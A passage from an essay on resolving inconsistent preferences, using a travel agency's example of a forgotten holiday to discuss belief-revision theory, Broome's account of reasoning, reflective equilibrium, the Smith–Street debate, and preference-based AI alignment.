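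N can't end up last in any of these cases, because the procedure never drops the newest judgement. If she had expressed the same three preferences in a different order, with A over B as the newest, N could have ended up first or last but not in the middle. Keeping the newest judgement makes sense if she has learned something since the earlier interview, but less sense if the later interviewer happened to start with a high anchor.

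The conflict at least affects only the order of the options in the cycle. If her old ranking was A, B, N, Cardiff, then Cardiff remains last whichever judgements are more important, because no comparison with Cardiff is part of the cycle.

Haret and Wallner also prove the converse. If a revision procedure adds nothing beyond the new judgement, the old ones and what follows from them, keeps whatever the conflict doesn't affect, and makes stable choices between old judgements from one revision to the next, then it behaves as if it followed an ordering of importance. A programmer whose repair rule meets these conditions has therefore ranked the customer's judgements by importance, even if she never wrote the ranking down.

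The stability condition needs a restriction, because one extra new judgement can change which old ones fit together. Suppose the old ranking is Amsterdam, B, N (the forgotten fortnight), Cardiff, with Amsterdam over B the most important judgement and N over Cardiff the least. The customer now says that she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. The procedure drops N over Cardiff, and the ranking becomes Cardiff, Amsterdam, B, N. If she had also said that she prefers N to Amsterdam, the procedure would have had to drop B over N, which would have let it keep N over Cardiff. The ranking would then have been N, Cardiff, Amsterdam, B. Haret and Wallner see nothing wrong with such cases, but they limit their stability condition to new judgements that don't interfere with each other in this way.

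The theory doesn't provide the ordering of importance. As a proof of concept, they offer one ordering that treats all old judgements as equally important and another that gives priority to those near the top of the ranking. The second puts N first in the original example, for a reason unrelated to holidays. They say they aim only to ensure that the choices are coherent, not to determine the right choice.

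The agency would probably prefer to rank judgements by how sure the customer is of them. If she has visited both cities, she is likely to be surest that she prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok. But keeping that judgement rules out only the middle place for N. Whether N comes first or last then depends on the two judgements about N, which she is least sure of. Using confidence also assumes that her confident answers are better guides to what is good for her than her hesitant ones, and coherence doesn't imply that.

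### What the customer can work out for herself

Perhaps the agency should simply show her the conflict and let her think. In *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018) examine how much such thinking can achieve. They formalise Broome's later work on reasoning, in which a person applies rules to attitudes she already has, and each rule adds a new attitude. For example, if she prefers A to B and B to N, a rule can lead her to prefer A to N.

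They sort the requirements of rationality by what each one demands:

| Type of requirement | Example | Can reasoning achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closedness: some attitudes require a further one | If she prefers A to B and B to N, she prefers A to N | Yes |
| Consistency: some attitudes may not occur together | She doesn't prefer A to B, B to N and N to A | No |
| Completeness: she must have at least one of several attitudes | She prefers B to N, prefers N to B, or is indifferent | Only at the risk of new conflicts |

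Their theorem on consistency has a short proof. She has to lose an attitude to become consistent, and reasoning of this kind only adds attitudes. In the example, it makes her more inconsistent. From A over B and B over N she infers A over N. From B over N and N over A she infers B over A, and from N over A and A over B she infers N over B. She now satisfies the transitivity rule but holds all three of her original preferences together with their opposites.

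Suppose the agency fills gaps with a default rule that everyone prefers the remembered fortnight in Bangkok to the forgotten one, N. The rule is harmless for a customer with no other relevant views. But it creates a cycle for a customer who prefers N to Cardiff and Cardiff to Bangkok and has never compared N with Bangkok. The opposite default would make someone else's preferences inconsistent, and so would a default of indifference. Dietrich and colleagues prove more generally that if every way of filling a gap would conflict with some consistent set of preferences, no set of rules can always fill the gap without ever creating an inconsistency.

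These limits come from Broome's view that nobody can reason to or from the absence of an attitude, but a computer program can do both. The agency's software can check whether a customer has already ranked Bangkok and N, directly or by implication, before it applies a default, and it can delete a judgement from the database. The theorems therefore don't show that the software must fail. But a program that deletes judgements needs a rule for choosing which ones, and that again requires an ordering of importance.

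People do lose preferences, and Dietrich and colleagues suggest several ways reasoning might indirectly contribute. It may remove the grounds for an attitude, which then disappears. An attitude may also fade because a newer one conflicts with it, or a conscious conclusion may displace an impulse. The agency should care which of these happened. If the customer preferred N to Amsterdam because she thought the pill also cured jet lag, and changes her mind on learning that it doesn't, the agency has a good reason to delete that judgement. If she has merely stopped expressing the preference by the next interview, the conflict is gone but the agency has learned little about what she values.

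They also offer an explanation of inconsistent choices that involves no mistake. A person may have no preference between two options, so that circumstances such as the page layout determine which one she picks each time. If this explains the customer's three answers, she has no conflicting judgements to revise, and the agency should record three gaps in her preferences. The agency needs to rule this out before it revises any of her answers.

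### Principles and cases

Moral philosophers usually deal with conflicting judgements by seeking reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice*. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, describe it as going back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases. Where the two conflict, we try different adjustments and keep the one that gives the most plausible system overall. Any judgement or principle can be revised. In a wide reflective equilibrium, the system must also take account of all relevant arguments and background theories.

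Suppose the customer justifies ranking Bangkok above N by the principle that a holiday is worth only what the traveller keeps from it. The interviewer asks about the customer's grandmother, who has dementia and recently spent a happy afternoon by the sea but had forgotten it by the evening. The customer is sure the afternoon did her grandmother good, although her principle implies that it didn't. The customer might change the principle so that enjoyment counts when it happens and memories add to it. The revised principle still supports Bangkok over N, and it removes one reason to doubt that N could be better than Amsterdam.

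The method gives her a reason to connect the forgotten fortnight to a familiar case, which transitivity cannot do. But she could also have kept her principle and decided that the afternoon was good only for the relatives who remember it. Both positions are coherent, so her choice depends on whether she finds the principle or the judgement about her grandmother more plausible.

For this reason, some defenders of the method require more than coherence. Baumberger and Brun hold that enough of the resulting commitments must have some credibility independent of how well they fit together. They also want the position to be a stable balance between the person's initial commitments and goals such as having a good theory.

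Philosophers disagree about which judgements should enter the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a permissive view that admits every opinion, however firm or hesitant. Rawls admitted only "considered judgements". To make one, a person must want to get the answer right, be calm, have nothing to gain or lose from her answer, and either feel confident of it or give the same answer over time.

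Requiring judgements to be confident or stable would be a serious problem for the agency, because it would exclude much of what customers think about the forgotten fortnight. N's place would then depend largely on principles drawn from holidays that people remember. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reject Rawls's filter partly because hesitant judgements may be valuable. They would assess such judgements during the process instead of removing them beforehand.

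Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) think the filter is too weak. Their example is someone who judges that "one is morally required to occasionally kill randomly". She might hold this view calmly, sincerely and confidently, and she could reach an equilibrium by adjusting all her other views to fit it. They contrast her with a scientist who starts with baseless assumptions about fruit flies. If he applies the best scientific methods correctly, he will have to revise his assumptions, but reflective equilibrium doesn't guarantee that she will revise hers. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the starting judgements must already be reasonable to some degree. Reflective equilibrium doesn't explain what makes them reasonable, which is then the interesting question.

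Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that a method isn't discredited just because a judgement that looks absurd to us could survive it, since the judgement might still be justifiable. They add that Kelly and McGrath underestimate the process, because the person who believes in random killing must take account of all her other commitments, the relevant theories and what other people think, so her judgement is extremely unlikely to last.

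This reply is convincing for almost anyone we are likely to meet, because they have thousands of other judgements that count against killing. But the protection comes from those judgements, and someone who started with very different ones would not have it. The reply therefore supports using the method on the agency's customers, but gives less support to the idea that reaching an equilibrium makes a person's judgements reasonable whatever they started with.

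### Would fully coherent people agree?

If everybody who reflected long enough reached the same equilibrium, the starting point wouldn't matter. Michael Smith defended a view of this kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person knows the relevant facts, and her desires form a coherent whole, which requires much more than transitivity.

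According to Smith, someone with many particular desires can ask whether a more general desire would explain and justify them. If it would, adopting it makes her desires more unified, and she may then have to abandon old ones that don't fit. The customer who wants her grandmother to have pleasant afternoons, and wants her friends to enjoy parties that they will soon forget, might come to want people to enjoy themselves whether or not they remember it. Smith holds that fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He argues that we treat reasons as the same for everyone when we discuss them, and that moral arguments have brought people to agree on questions that once divided them, such as slavery.

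Sharon Street rejects this convergence in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argues that there could be "ideally coherent eccentrics", whose values are alien to ours but who make no mistake in reasoning. One is a Caligula who wants only to maximise other people's suffering, and another cares only about counting blades of grass. Street thinks they seem irrational to us partly because we picture ordinary human beings, whose many other desires would conflict with these. A fully coherent Caligula would be very unlike anyone we know.

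The title refers to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains on every day except future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. On one reading, his preferences change at midnight, and once it is Tuesday he bitterly regrets what he arranged. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that proposes a different reading from Street's, credits her with observing that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict. A customer who didn't care about days she would later forget would be in a similar position. She would accept a miserable fortnight in Bangkok for a small discount, and regret it every day until she took the pill.

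Caligula is the harder case for Smith. His desires are as unified as those of someone who wants only to minimise suffering, because one general desire explains and justifies all the particular ones. Reversing everything the kind person wants preserves that unity, much as reversing every label left the language models' rankings consistent. Smith could answer that Caligula hasn't yet heard every argument and that the best ones would change his mind. But he would need to say what those arguments are and why they should move someone who cares only about causing suffering. The agreement people have reached so far doesn't settle the dispute, because Street can explain it by their shared biology and largely shared upbringing.

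If Smith is right, only one set of basic desires is fully coherent. Under his richer notion of coherence, some preferences would then be irrational whatever else a person wants, which transitivity never implies. A designer who builds this notion into a learner goes beyond coherence requirements in the sense used so far and makes a substantial claim about value that she would have to defend.

For the forgotten fortnight, Smith's view implies that there is a correct answer to whether enjoyment counts when nobody remembers it, and that every customer would accept that answer after perfect reflection. They might still rank N differently because some dislike heat. But nobody has completed that reflection, so the agency would know only that an answer exists. On Street's view, one customer might still value enjoyment for itself after perfect reflection while another valued only what she remembers,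 so the agency would have to find out which kind of customer it was serving.

### Reasons and roles in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that designers shouldn't treat preferences as basic. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a learner trained only on which options a person preferred is unlikely to extend those preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse.

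They propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options separately by each thing she cares about, such as enjoyment or honesty. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she chooses based on the resulting preferences, even if they are incomplete.

This can turn a conflict between judgements into a more useful question. Suppose Amsterdam costs 800 dollars, Bangkok 1,200 and the forgotten fortnight (N) 600. The customer says she prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok because it is cheaper, Bangkok to N because she would remember Bangkok, and N to Amsterdam because N is warm and costs less. Suppose also that she assigns one fixed dollar value to warm weather and another to remembering a trip, and that these values add up.

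Preferring Amsterdam to Bangkok then means that warmth is worth less than 400 dollars to her. Preferring Bangkok to N means that remembering is worth more than 600. Preferring N to Amsterdam means that warmth plus the 200 dollars she saves is worth more than remembering. No two values meet all three conditions, but changing either value can change which judgement has to go:

| Worth of remembering | Worth of warmth | Ranking | Judgement dropped |
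|---|---|---|---|
| $650 | $350 | A, B, N | N over A |
| $650 | $500 | B, N, A | A over B |
| $500 | $350 | N, A, B | B over N |

The interviewer can now ask how much remembering a holiday is worth to her, instead of asking which of her three answers she wants to take back. The new question is probably easier for her to think about, and her answer also applies to other forgotten holidays.

The value premise is still there. "Remembering a fortnight is worth 500 dollars" is a claim about what is better, and someone had to decide to include warmth, memory and price but leave out the customer's safety and her family's feelings. She can now see the premise and object to it, whereas with a single score from a reward model she could have objected only to the score.

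Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can be good enough in narrow settings where people readily trade one value for another, such as travel planning. That is reasonable for choosing between two flights, but less so for the forgotten fortnight, because many customers have never traded enjoyment against memory and may not be willing to.

For general-purpose assistants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing the user's preferences as the target with the standards that a good assistant should meet. A good assistant doesn't assume that preferences from one context carry over to another. It recognises that some choices are hard and helps the person make them with the best information available, without pretending to know which option is better. It also respects other people's interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think training from human feedback already works somewhat like this,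 because judges typically rate how helpful or harmless an answer is, not how much they personally like it.

For the agency, these standards would rule out selling the fortnight to someone who hadn't understood the pill, wherever N ranked. They would also allow the learner to leave N unranked. But they rest on value premises, for example that a customer's right to decide matters more than sparing her a difficult decision. The agency's owners might disagree and think that a good travel agent closes the sale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to derive the standards from anything neutral, and say that society will have to decide on them collectively. They therefore state their value premises openly, and replace some premises about holidays with premises about how to treat people choosing one.

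### When the conflict remains

The agency should next ask the customer more questions, chosen to distinguish between the possible repairs. In the example, it should ask how much she values warmth as well as remembering, since the first two rows of the table differ only in warmth. It can also show her the three repaired rankings and ask which she would accept. It should vary the order of the rankings between customers, since one with no settled value to report might simply pick the first. A new answer shouldn't override the old ones just because it is new.

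Asking takes effort, and the customer may still be torn. The agency can then defer by leaving the decision to her when she books, or by not offering the fortnight until it knows more. Withholding the fortnight has the same effect on her as ranking it last, so it isn't neutral. Whether withholding it is the safer error depends on what is at stake. She can book the fortnight next year if the agency was too cautious, but she can't recover the memory of a trip she has already taken. A designer who gives that permanent loss more weight than the enjoyment other customers miss is making a value judgement, and should record it as one.

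The remaining option is to keep several rankings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend something similar for moral arguments, where a set of premises may support several defensible positions and keeping them all guards against dogmatism. The agency would keep the rankings from all three repairs and act only on the conclusions they share. If Cardiff comes last in each, it can advise her against Cardiff with some confidence. With many conflicts, it shouldn't store every ranking, since ten unrelated cycles of three allow 59,049 combinations of repairs. It can store the judgements instead and work out the shared conclusions when it needs them.

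Combining the rankings by majority vote would bring back the original cycle, as it did for the three customers who disagreed about the cities. Choosing the safest option doesn't always help either. With the dollar values in the table, if she books Amsterdam she loses nothing compared with her best option if the first row is right, 100 dollars if the second is and 50 if the third is. For Bangkok the losses are 50, nothing and 100, and for N they are 100, 50 and nothing. Every holiday has a worst loss of 100 dollars and an average loss of 50.

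She may still want the agency to book something. Philosophers illustrate the problem of choosing without a preference with Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to go to one rather than the other. Dietrich and colleagues doubt that reasoning alone can settle the ass's choice, because whatever leads it to intend to go left could equally lead it to intend to go right as well. If the customer agrees, the agency's software can avoid this problem by picking one of the three holidays at random. It should record that the choice was random, because a learner that later used her choices as data would otherwise treat the booking as a preference.
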